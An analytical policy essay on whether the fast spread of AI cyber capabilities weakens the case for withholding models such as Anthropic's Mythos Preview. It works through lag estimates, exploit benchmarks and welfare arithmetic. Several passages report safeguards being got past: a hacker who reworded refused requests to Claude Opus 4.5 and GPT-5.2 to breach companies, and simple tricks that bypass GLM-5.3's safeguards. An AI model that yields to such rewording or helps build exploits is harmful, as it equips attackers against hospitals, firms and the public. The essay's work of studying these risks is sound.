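# Does the rapid spread of AI capabilities reduce the costs and benefits of withholding them equally?

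## What is being withheld, from whom, and how soon do others have it?

Withholding, in AI policy, means keeping a capability from the public after a developer has built it. Some developers keep a dangerous capability from everyone. Others give access to vetted users, meaning people or organisations whose identity, purpose and security the developer has checked. In both cases the worry is dual use, meaning that the skill that helps an engineer find a hole in a bank's software also helps a thief. Both approaches also create excluded users, the many people who have good reasons to want the capability but do not get it.

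Withholding seldom lasts, because a rival trains a similar model, or publishes one that anybody can copy, or someone steals the original. This spread is called diffusion, and the lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and the appearance of a comparable one elsewhere. For AI models in 2026, the lag was mostly a matter of months. A four-month wait seems like a small grievance for an excluded user and a small obstacle for an attacker, so it matters a good deal how long the wait really is, and for which skill. Most of the evidence comes from one case in 2026.

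### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to sell it. According to Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, access is for defensive use only, through a programme named Project Glasswing.

The danger lay in software security. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended, such as handing over control of the machine. An exploit is a working attack built on such a mistake. A patch is code that corrects the mistake, but it protects only the machines on which it is installed. Whoever finds a vulnerability first can use the same finding to start work on a patch or an exploit.

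According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name the model's ability to build exploits as one of the primary reasons for its limited release. It could turn a vulnerability into an "exploit primitive" (a small, dependable trick, such as writing to a part of memory that should be off limits) and then join several primitives into a complete attack. Someone who has the complete attack can use it the same day, without the skilled work needed to develop one from a description of the flaw.

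Platformer reported at launch that more than 40 large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, would get access to scan their own systems and widely used open-source code. Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic put the initial group at roughly 50 and added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, with more representation for power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. All the partners had software with such wide reach that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

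That criterion has little to do with whether an applicant is trustworthy. It excludes careful researchers who work alone and small firms with an honest need to check their own products. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had them at the time. Even if Anthropic's estimate is ten times too high, the excluded users with a serious defensive purpose outnumbered the vetted ones by roughly a hundred to one.

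Excluded organisations could still buy Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on Anthropic's weaker public models. Anthropic also planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program to give more organisations Mythos-level help with specific defensive tasks. It later released the next generation in two versions. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, which only vetted organisations can use. Excluded users could then use most of the model, but not its restricted cybersecurity function. This exclusion was much narrower than the one in April, though the missing function may still be the only one that matters to a hospital's security team.

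Anthropic presented all this as temporary. It said that it was working towards general access but first needed safeguards precise enough to stop attackers without stopping defenders, which, to its knowledge, no one had yet built. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that there was "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Stamos's guess points to October 2026 and Anthropic's forecast to somewhere between December 2026 and June 2027, but the two hardly conflict, because Stamos was speaking only of bug-finding in open-weight models, while Anthropic meant models that matched Mythos more broadly, at many companies.

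A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and in effect they are the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and handles every request there, so it can watch for misuse, refuse requests, or ban customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a private machine, and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer can never recall the copies. If a rival develops a withheld capability and releases the weights, everyone who has the hardware or can afford to rent it gains access. Most people still lack access if the rival keeps its model closed and offers it only to customers it has vetted.

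### How long the lag proved to be

Anthropic's publicly announced lead over other closed developers lasted 16 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the date given in the research group Epoch AI's table of models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, found GPT-5.5 among the strongest it had seen on cyber tasks and the second to finish one of its simulated attacks from start to end, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. The release gave excluded users only limited help, because OpenAI also restricts access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits.

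Open-weight models took longer to catch up, and their lag has been measured more. AISI published its first public estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a single model that month in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI collects its own estimates in *Open-weight models* as they come out, and the news site The Decoder reports one more, by Lyptus Research. The methods vary, but the basic idea is to find the earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and count the months between them.

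| Source | Date of estimate | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | 2025, internal | Cyber, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| The Decoder (Lyptus Research) | 2026 | Offensive cyber, by the time a task takes a human | 5.7 months |
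| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all domains together | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short, self-contained cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, best open model | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's work is the most informative of these on cyber because it gives the detailed results behind the number. AISI tested each model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in the field. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. It was also cheaper, at $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 did less well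 on the long simulated attacks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", an attacker has to cross a corporate network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model of the previous November, and no further.

Every closed model in those comparisons is older than Mythos Preview. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It said that its figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, and for a while they did not. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code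 execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. More than three months after Mythos Preview, the strongest open model still could not complete the kind of exploit that had led Anthropic to withhold its model.

Four weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. KrASIA reports that Z.ai delayed the public release for about two weeks of security checks and reserved the most sensitive functions for selected partners and verified users. The new model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3. Z.ai then released the weights, less than five months after Anthropic's April announcement.

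At the end of September, Anthropic's own researchers acknowledged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start on attackers and that comparable models "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They also cite a CAISI assessment of 17 September that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. By this account, the lag was shorter than both Stamos's guess and the low end of Anthropic's own range, although Anthropic's forecast was about "many" companies and this is only one.

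The match is less close than the word "arrived" suggests. Baptista and Chen give Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours against 247. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attacks, and it finished 3 of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leaders. Epoch AI's estimate fits Anthropic's reading least well. On its cyber index, GLM-5.3 stands where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos Preview.

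GLM-5.3 most likely has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but is less reliable. Whether it is good enough depends on the task. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For an attacker who wants to do this, GLM-5.3 is an adequate substitute, meaning a model good enough for the particular task, regardless of its place on an index.

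### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in the table comes from the choice of task. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills with very different lags. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The open model had therefore caught up at finding flaws within the summer, but it remained well behind at building exploits. For some purposes there may never have been much of a lag. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests.

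A model can hack competently for ten minutes but lose track of the task after an hour, and AISI admits that it cannot tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked hacking skill or failed to sustain a long task. It is also unclear what should count as success. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. Kimi K3 had therefore caught up if a single success is enough, but it was far less reliable. A single success might be enough for an attacker who can cheaply try ten times in a simulation, where clumsy attempts don't set off alarms as they can on real networks.

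In these measurements, open models do not consistently trail further in one domain than in another. Epoch AI finds a longer lag on cyber than on general capability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Between 2025 and mid-2026, Epoch AI's general lag rose from 3 months to 4, while AISI's cyber lag fell. Some of this is noise, and some reflects which model had just come out. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. A developer that focuses on one skill this way can close the gap there and leave it open elsewhere.

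Such practice also makes scores on public tests harder to interpret. Anyone can run ExploitBench, so any developer can see what kind of problems it contains and train on similar ones. The model's score then rises partly because it has become better at hacking in general and partly because it has become better at that kind of problem. Private tests, which the developer has never seen, help separate the two effects, which is a good reason to give weight to government institutes that have them. Assessments made at launch tend to be more favourable to the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to GPT-5.5 in agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself. That would put the lag at under two months. CAISI, using a wider set of tests, found the same model comparable to GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

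Test results also depend on the testers' effort. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take humans 3.1 hours when given two million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and tasks that take 10.5 hours when given ten million. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. If so, the true lag is a little shorter than it reported.

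*How far behind are open models?* raises two further problems with measuring the lag. When analysts look for the first model to pass a threshold on a benchmark, that model will tend to have had some luck. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of an early lucky pass, and the lag comes out too long. The second problem is which date the lag should be assigned to. DeepSeek R1, an open model, matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months. That figure can be assigned to R1's release, as a measure of how far behind R1 was, or to o1-preview's release, as a measure of how long OpenAI's lead would last, which nobody could have known at the time.

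A developer deciding whether to withhold a capability needs to know how soon others will have it, but can only measure past lags. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later estimated, from about fifteen cyber benchmarks that mostly test exploit building, that the model was around 7 months ahead of the trend. Open models usually trail by 4 to 7 months, so an open equivalent would be due 11 to 14 months after April, in the spring of 2027. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, one arrived in under five months, but Epoch AI's cyber index suggests that a full equivalent had still not arrived by October. A developer that bases its policy on an expected lag should allow for being wrong by a factor of two or three.

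Some observers conclude from this that withholding is no longer useful. A commentary in Lawfare, which anticipates a Mythos-level model on every desk, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should work on securing their systems instead. If that is right about attackers, one might likewise conclude that excluded users' losses are only temporary.

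The safety value of withholding a capability is the harm it is expected to prevent, not merely postpone. The cost of exclusion is what excluded users lose, including any unfairness beyond the material loss. Suppose the lag before others have the capability drops from twelve months to four. If the safety value and the cost of exclusion both fall to a third, their ratio is unchanged, and a developer that was right to withhold at twelve months is still right at four. If the safety value falls to a tenth while the cost only halves, the same policy may now do more harm than good. Most of the safety value could also remain while most of the cost disappears. Does a lag of months reduce the unfairness and the safety value by the same proportion?

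## When would the costs and benefits shrink by the same proportion?

The costs and benefits would shrink by the same proportion if a single public release ended the wait for everyone. Suppose a developer withholds a model today, and L months from now a rival publishes the weights of an equally good one. Attackers and excluded users then get the capability on the same day. Until that day, each month of withholding prevents some harm and deprives excluded users of some benefit, and a shorter wait means fewer such months.

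*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, says that heavy restriction significantly reduces misuse but also shuts out skilled defenders who have no institution to vouch for them.

### The arithmetic

Let b(t) be the harm that withholding prevents in month t, and c(t) the loss to excluded users that month. The safety value of a lag of L months is B(L) = b(1) + b(2) + … + b(L), and the cost of exclusion is C(L) = c(1) + c(2) + … + c(L).

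The ratio B(L)/C(L) is the same for every L if and only if b(t)/c(t) is the same in every month. If B is k times C at every lag, then the increase in B from L − 1 to L months is k times the increase in C. Those increases are the harm prevented and the loss in month L, so b(t) is k times c(t) in every month. Conversely, if b(t) is k times c(t) in every month, their sums over any number of months have that ratio too. The flows can change over time as long as they change by the same proportion. For example, both could halve every month.

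The comparison is easiest when costs and benefits build up at a steady rate. Suppose that each month withholding prevents 10 units of harm and deprives excluded users of 4 units of benefit. The table compares a twelve-month lag with a three-month lag, then changes one assumption at a time.

| | Twelve-month lag | Three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 120 | 30 |
| Loss to excluded users | 48 | 12 |
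| Net gain | 72 | 18 |
| Net gain with a fixed cost of 20 | 52 | −2 |
| Net gain if half the twelve-month loss falls in the first month (no fixed cost) | 72 | about 2 |

In the basic case the ratio is 2.5 at both lags, so the shorter lag reduces both costs and benefits to a quarter without changing whether withholding is worthwhile. This holds even for someone who doesn't know how to weigh unfairness against hacked hospitals, because whatever relative weights they choose apply equally at both lags.

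Here the safety value and the cost fall by the same proportion but not by the same amount. The safety value falls by 90 units and the cost by 36. If both had fallen by 36, leaving 84 and 12, the net gain would have stayed at 72 and the ratio would have risen to 7. With steady flows and no fixed costs, the two can fall by the same number of units only if b equals c, in which case withholding has no net gain at any lag. In this example, withholding still has a net gain of 18 units after both fall, although a security team might reasonably forgo it if it had more valuable work to do.

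The fixed cost changes whether withholding is worthwhile. Someone has to write the criteria, check applicants, inspect their security and build a way to serve them separately, and most of this work is the same whether the restriction lasts three months or a year. If the work costs 20 units and each month of withholding brings in 6, withholding needs a lag of at least three and a third months to break even, so a three-month lag falls just short.

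A one-off loss from release can also favour withholding. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the choice between controlled access and open weights. Welfare in the model is the discounted sum of benefits minus harms over time, less a one-time loss. In the baseline, only open release incurs this loss, because nobody can recall copied weights. A developer that keeps its own weights private avoids causing the loss, but if a rival's weights will be out in three months anyway, the developer has mostly delayed it.

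The timing of losses matters as much as fixed costs. If the total loss over twelve months stays at 48 but half of it falls in the first month, because some excluded users had a deadline, the loss is 24 in the first month and about 2.2 in each later month. A three-month lag then causes a loss of about 28 against a benefit of 30, so the ratio of benefit to loss drops from 2.5 to barely above 1. A lag shorter than about 2.8 months does more harm than good. The twelve-month totals are the same in both cases, so comparing them would not show this difference.

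The benefits can also be concentrated early. If half of the 120 units of prevented harm come in the first month, a three-month lag prevents about 71 units at a cost of 12, which is a better ratio than the longer wait gives. We therefore need to know whether the costs or the benefits are concentrated early before we can use unequal shrinkage as an argument against withholding.

### What equal shrinkage assumes

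Six assumptions make the simple calculation work.

1. Harm prevented and losses suffered keep a constant ratio from month to month, which steady flows guarantee. Deadlines break this, and so does a rush of early attacks.
2. Attackers and excluded users wait equally long. A state that steals the weights in week two does not.
3. Nothing outlasts the wait. An attacker whom the restriction stopped in May doesn't carry out the same attack in September, no patch from the waiting period goes on protecting people afterwards, and no excluded firm goes under.
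4. There are no fixed costs.
5. It happens once. A developer that withholds each new model for three months, one after another, may keep the same people permanently a step behind.
6. Unfairness is proportional to duration, so that a four-month exclusion is a third as unfair as a twelve-month one. Many people would say that part of the wrong is in being turned away at all.

Some of these assumptions are common in formal work. Commey's model also has the delay cost of a staged release grow in strict proportion to its length, at 0.10 units a year, and treats access as all or nothing. But it departs from the second assumption by having attackers and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. It explicitly rules out common shocks, meaning events that would give both sides the capability at once. The release of GLM-5.3's weights looks a lot like a common shock, while theft and private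 deals look more like Commey's independent channels. Equal shrinkage is most plausible when the capability spreads through one big open-weight release that everyone can use immediately, and becomes less plausible the more it spreads by routes open to only some people.

The lag also differs by task. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that restricting a particular model still delays specific exploit chains against specific products, but achieves much less delay at the level of the policy debate. So, strictly speaking, B(L) and C(L) are both sums over many tasks, each with its own lag. For the two to shrink by the same proportion, the tasks attackers care about must become available at about the same rate as the tasks excluded users care about.

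### When nobody knows the lag

If the simple assumptions hold, a developer's uncertainty about the lag hardly matters. The net gain is 6 units per month of lag, so a lag that is equally likely to be three or twelve months has an expected net gain of 45 units, the same as a lag known to be seven and a half months. More importantly, the net gain is positive at any lag, so the developer's choice is right even if it badly misjudges its rivals.

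The costs and benefits also shrink by the same proportion under a more realistic kind of randomness. In Commey's model, a substitute can arrive at any moment, and its chance of arriving in any given month stays the same until it does. Suppose attackers and excluded users are waiting for the same substitute, and the average wait drops from twelve months to three. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, the safety value and the cost of exclusion both shrink by a factor of about 3.2. The factor is less than 4 because discounting reduces both amounts more over the longer wait.

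With a fixed cost, the length of the lag matters. Suppose a developer expects a lag of six months but could be wrong by a factor of three, which is a fair allowance given the record of 2026. Its net gain could be anywhere from −8 (two months) to 88 (eighteen months), so restricting is a good bet that will sometimes lose. A short lag can also be a reason not to start a restriction without being a reason to end one. If a developer has already spent its 20 units when a rival announces a release three months away, it should carry on, because it can't recover the 20 and each further month still brings in 6. A developer that hears the same announcement before setting anything up should not start, because three months would bring in only 18.

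If losses are concentrated early, the average lag no longer determines the expected loss. In the example with the deadline, a lag that is certain to last three months causes a loss of 28 units. A lag that is equally likely to last half a month or five and a half months also averages three months, but its expected loss is only about 23 units, because the shorter lag avoids half of the first month's large loss and the longer one adds only later months, when losses are small.

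In the steady case, withholding has no best length. If it is worthwhile for one month, it is worthwhile for every month after that, so a longer lag is always better. Few people believe this. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing" and a good balance between safety and a useful open ecosystem. A delay can strike a good balance only if further months eventually stop being worthwhile, which means the ratio of b to c must fall as the wait goes on. Anyone who thinks a restriction can be too long as well as too short therefore implicitly rejects equal shrinkage.

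### The argument that diffusion makes restriction pointless

Many people in the public debate in June 2026 went further than equal shrinkage and argued that fast diffusion makes restriction useless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, illustrates this view with a hacker whose working files reached the security firm OALABS Research. The man had broken into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often with vague prompts that showed little skill. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each refusal by rewording his request. Neither model was at the frontier by June, and Uren thinks the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 would now work just as well.

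Critics also made this argument against a government ban that month. On 12 June the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for all customers to comply. Security leaders objected in an open letter, writing that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could replicate the capability at issue, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that any ban at best delays the problem "for a short while". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that if older models can largely do what Mythos did, Anthropic's argument for restricting access "collapses".

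The same facts that lower the benefit of withholding (B) also lower its cost (C). If older models can largely do what Mythos did, excluded users have those models too, so most of their complaint fails along with Anthropic's argument for withholding Mythos.

It's easy to overlook that open models can reduce the cost of restriction as well as its benefit. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, counts only the reduced benefit. It cites tests by Aisle in which all eight open models detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, including a small model priced at $0.11 per million tokens. R Street concludes that tiered access doesn't keep capable models from attackers, but does keep frontier models from defenders who weren't selected. But a hospital that wasn't selected can run the small model too, which reduces the cost of excluding it from the frontier models.

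A better argument against withholding AI capabilities doesn't depend on their spread. If a bank and its attacker have the same AI system, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix the flaws it finds. If defenders generally have this advantage, each month of withholding hurts the defenders who lack access more than it hinders attackers. Withholding would then do net harm if the capabilities took three months to spread, and more if they took twelve.

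A short lag before rivals catch up weakens the case for restriction if the costs don't shrink along with the benefits. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) comes closest to arguing this. It holds that restricting access works only in the immediate short term, and that it draws money and political attention away from patching while concentrating control over AI in a few companies. A government can't recover the attention it gave to export orders once a rival model appears, and the concentration of power may also persist. A three-month lag may bring too little benefit to justify these fixed or lasting costs. But that depends on how large the costs are, which Stimson doesn't estimate, and it concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* also expects fast diffusion, but concludes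 that defenders should hurry to use the limited window they have. Schneier, too, allows that a delay might be useful if people spent it working out what to do, though he sees no body capable of organising that.

Export-control law has dealt with this problem for decades. The policy statement in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code states that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective" at keeping them from buyers, and separately requires full consideration of the effect on the American economy. Congress earlier exempted goods that were freely available abroad in significant quantities and comparable quality, unless the President found that lifting the controls would harm national security. If controls stayed on such goods, the President had to open negotiations with the foreign governments concerned to end that availability, in effect trying to lengthen the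 lag.

Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) warn Congress in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018* that controls may be ineffective if foreign sources exist and may also put American firms at a disadvantage. As foreign alternatives spread, the seller loses more from the controls and the excluded buyer loses less. When a foreign firm offers the same machine tool, the barred customer loses little and the American manufacturer loses the sale. Faster diffusion therefore makes an export control less useful and more expensive for the country that imposes it. The distinction between seller and buyer also matters for AI, because a rival model that draws customers away from Anthropic reduces the loss to users whom Anthropic turned away.

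The June order shows how a restriction can have a substantial cost but almost no benefit when it covers much more than the capability that prompted it. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the order appeared to rest on a narrow way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that the ability it exposed was widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5. If so, the lag for that ability was zero and suspending the model prevented almost nothing. But customers lost the whole model, including everything else they used it for. According to *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, the government believed that users could disable the guardrails and reach the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Alex Stamos told Axios were still unmatched at building autonomous attacks. The company and the government therefore disagreed about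 which capability the order withheld, and so about which lag applied.

In the same article Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, asks whether a given restriction meaningfully reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". Commey works through a case of the second kind, in which a hostile state already has an adequate substitute for the model and domestic defenders don't. Restricting the model doesn't make the state less capable, but it leaves the defenders without one. Open release with safeguards is then better if its yearly gains, in defence and other benefits, exceed the added misuse by opportunistic attackers plus the yearly equivalent of the one-time loss. At Commey's discount rate, a one-time loss of 10 units is equivalent to 3.5 units a year. The critics of restriction have a sound argument in this case, but it depends on the state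 having a substitute and the defenders having none. If both had one, the defenders would also gain little from the release.

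## Do attackers and excluded users get a substitute at the same time?

The lags measured in 2026 are the times between one model's release and another's, but not everyone can use a model as soon as it is released. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, an intelligence service may already have had something as good, through theft or its own research. A criminal who knew how to set up a model could start using it that week. A town council might benefit only once a supplier had built the model into a scanning product, and a firm whose lawyers forbid Chinese software might not benefit at all.

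The safety value of withholding a capability depends on how long attackers wait for a substitute, while what excluded users lose depends on how long they wait for one. These waits can differ, so a single lag figure doesn't describe either of them. If diffusion speeds up only for attackers, the safety value shrinks and the excluded users' loss stays the same.

### A model with two waits

Commey's model treats these waits separately. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, have the means to seek a substitute while the original is restricted. Opportunistic attackers act only when access takes little money or effort. Distributed defenders, the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software, correspond closely to excluded users with a security purpose.

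Suppose a developer restricts a model. Sophisticated adversaries get an adequate substitute after a random time TS, and distributed defenders get one after a random time TD. Both times refer to one particular capability, because adequacy depends on the task. Each time follows an exponential distribution, so a substitute that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each month. The average wait in years is one divided by the yearly rate, which is λS for adversaries and λD for defenders. Commey's baseline sets λS at 0.95 and λD at 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43.

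Each rate is a sum over channels: independent development, theft, leaks, copying a model by training on its answers, access bought through intermediaries, and rival releases. For example, a group that expects successful thefts at a rate of 0.3 a year and usable foreign releases at 0.6 a year has a total rate of 0.9 and waits about 13 months on average. A defender who won't steal has only the foreign releases and waits an average of 20 months. The main reason to expect λS to be the higher rate is that sophisticated adversaries can use nearly every channel open to defenders, plus several others.

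To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each spends with the capability, counting later years for less at a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. For a group that gets a substitute at rate λ, the total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). This rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage exactly when their rate, λS, exceeds the defenders' rate, λD. At the baseline rates, the adversaries have about 2.09 discounted years of access and the defenders 1.90, a gap of roughly two months. This advantage is an average, and defenders would still get their substitute first about 42% of the time.

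Commey calls these results elementary, and the condition on λS and λD nearly restates who is faster. The condition is still useful because people often look at only one of the two rates before claiming that restriction mainly delays attackers or mainly delays defenders.

The benefits and costs of withholding can shrink almost equally even when adversaries and defenders get substitutes at different rates. A group's expected discounted time without the capability is 1/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which it gets a substitute and ρ is the discount rate. If a wave of open releases quadruples λ for both groups, that time falls by a factor of 3.2 for adversaries and 3.0 for defenders. If adversaries get better at theft and only their λ quadruples, the safety benefit of withholding from them still falls by a factor of 3.2, but the loss to excluded defenders doesn't fall.

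### What a release adds by a given date

Policymakers often want to know who would gain most from a release by some date, say a year from now. By time t, a group under restriction has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises that probability to 1. If the capability is worth q to the group, release therefore adds

q · e^(−λt)

to what the group could expect to have anyway. At the baseline rates, after one year, release adds 0.39q for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50q for distributed defenders. After two years it adds 0.15q and 0.25q. The additions shrink for everyone, but they shrink faster for the adversaries, so defenders' share of what release adds goes up.

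Release favors defenders more if the groups' waits for a substitute differ more. Suppose adversaries wait three months on average and defenders nine. These waits are closer to the pace of 2026 than Commey's baseline is. Six months after the restriction began, release would add 0.14q for adversaries and 0.51q for defenders, nearly four times as much.

Commey gives two cases in which the conclusion reverses. In one, defenders find substitutes faster (λD = 1.5) than adversaries do (λS = 0.2). After a year, release adds 0.82q for the adversaries and 0.22q for the defenders, who mostly have a substitute by then. This could happen where an allied government or a large supplier equips defenders quickly and adversaries are isolated.

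In the other case, adversaries get a substitute faster but gain far more from the capability. With λS at 2, λD at 0.5, and the capability worth five times as much to adversaries, release adds 0.68 units for them after a year and 0.61 for defenders. Commey's baseline has a mild version of this, since the capability is worth 1.10 to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. There, release adds more for adversaries during the first seven months or so, and more for defenders after that. The lags measured in 2026 were mostly under seven months, so two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about who gains more if one judges a release by its first half-year and the other by its second year.

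### When faster adversaries make release the better choice

Who gains most capability is not the same question as whether to release. Release also equips opportunistic attackers, nobody can undo it, and it brings benefits that have nothing to do with security. Commey compares total welfare under broad release and under controlled access, first in a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to adversaries' capability. As λS goes up, release looks steadily better, because it gives adversaries less that they wouldn't soon have had. If there is a point at which release overtakes control, it comes at

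λS* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

θ is the share of the harm from adversaries that the other effects of release do not offset. It equals (H − G)/H, where H is the harm adversaries would do if release gave them the capability today and restriction would have kept it from them forever. G is the net gain from release in every other respect, which is better defence and wider benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and any one-time loss.

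| G as a share of H | Threshold rate λS* (per year) | Release is better if adversaries' average wait is under |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.35 | 2.9 years |
| One fifth | 1.4 | 8.6 months |
| One tenth | 3.15 | 3.8 months |
| Zero or negative | none | never |

The last row matters for the argument that attackers will soon have the capability anyway. If sophisticated adversaries could get a substitute tomorrow, the extra harm that release would let them do would fall close to zero, but nothing else would change. If release otherwise does more harm than good, it remains the worse choice however fast the capability spreads. If G is larger than H, release was already better before anyone else had the capability.

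For the full comparison, Commey models harm as rising more than proportionally as adversaries pull ahead, and tries 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. These include the speed of each group, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the productivity of many independent defenders, and the loss from not being able to recall the weights.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Share of settings in which it does best |
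|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders first, then everyone | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Users of a hosted or gated service, indefinitely | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

The 18% in the table is the share of settings in which controlled access does best, not the probability that it is right. All the inputs are illustrative, because Commey chose the ranges to show competing mechanisms and did not estimate them from data. With wider ranges, controlled access does best in 32.3% of settings, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. With narrower ranges, it does best in 7.7%.

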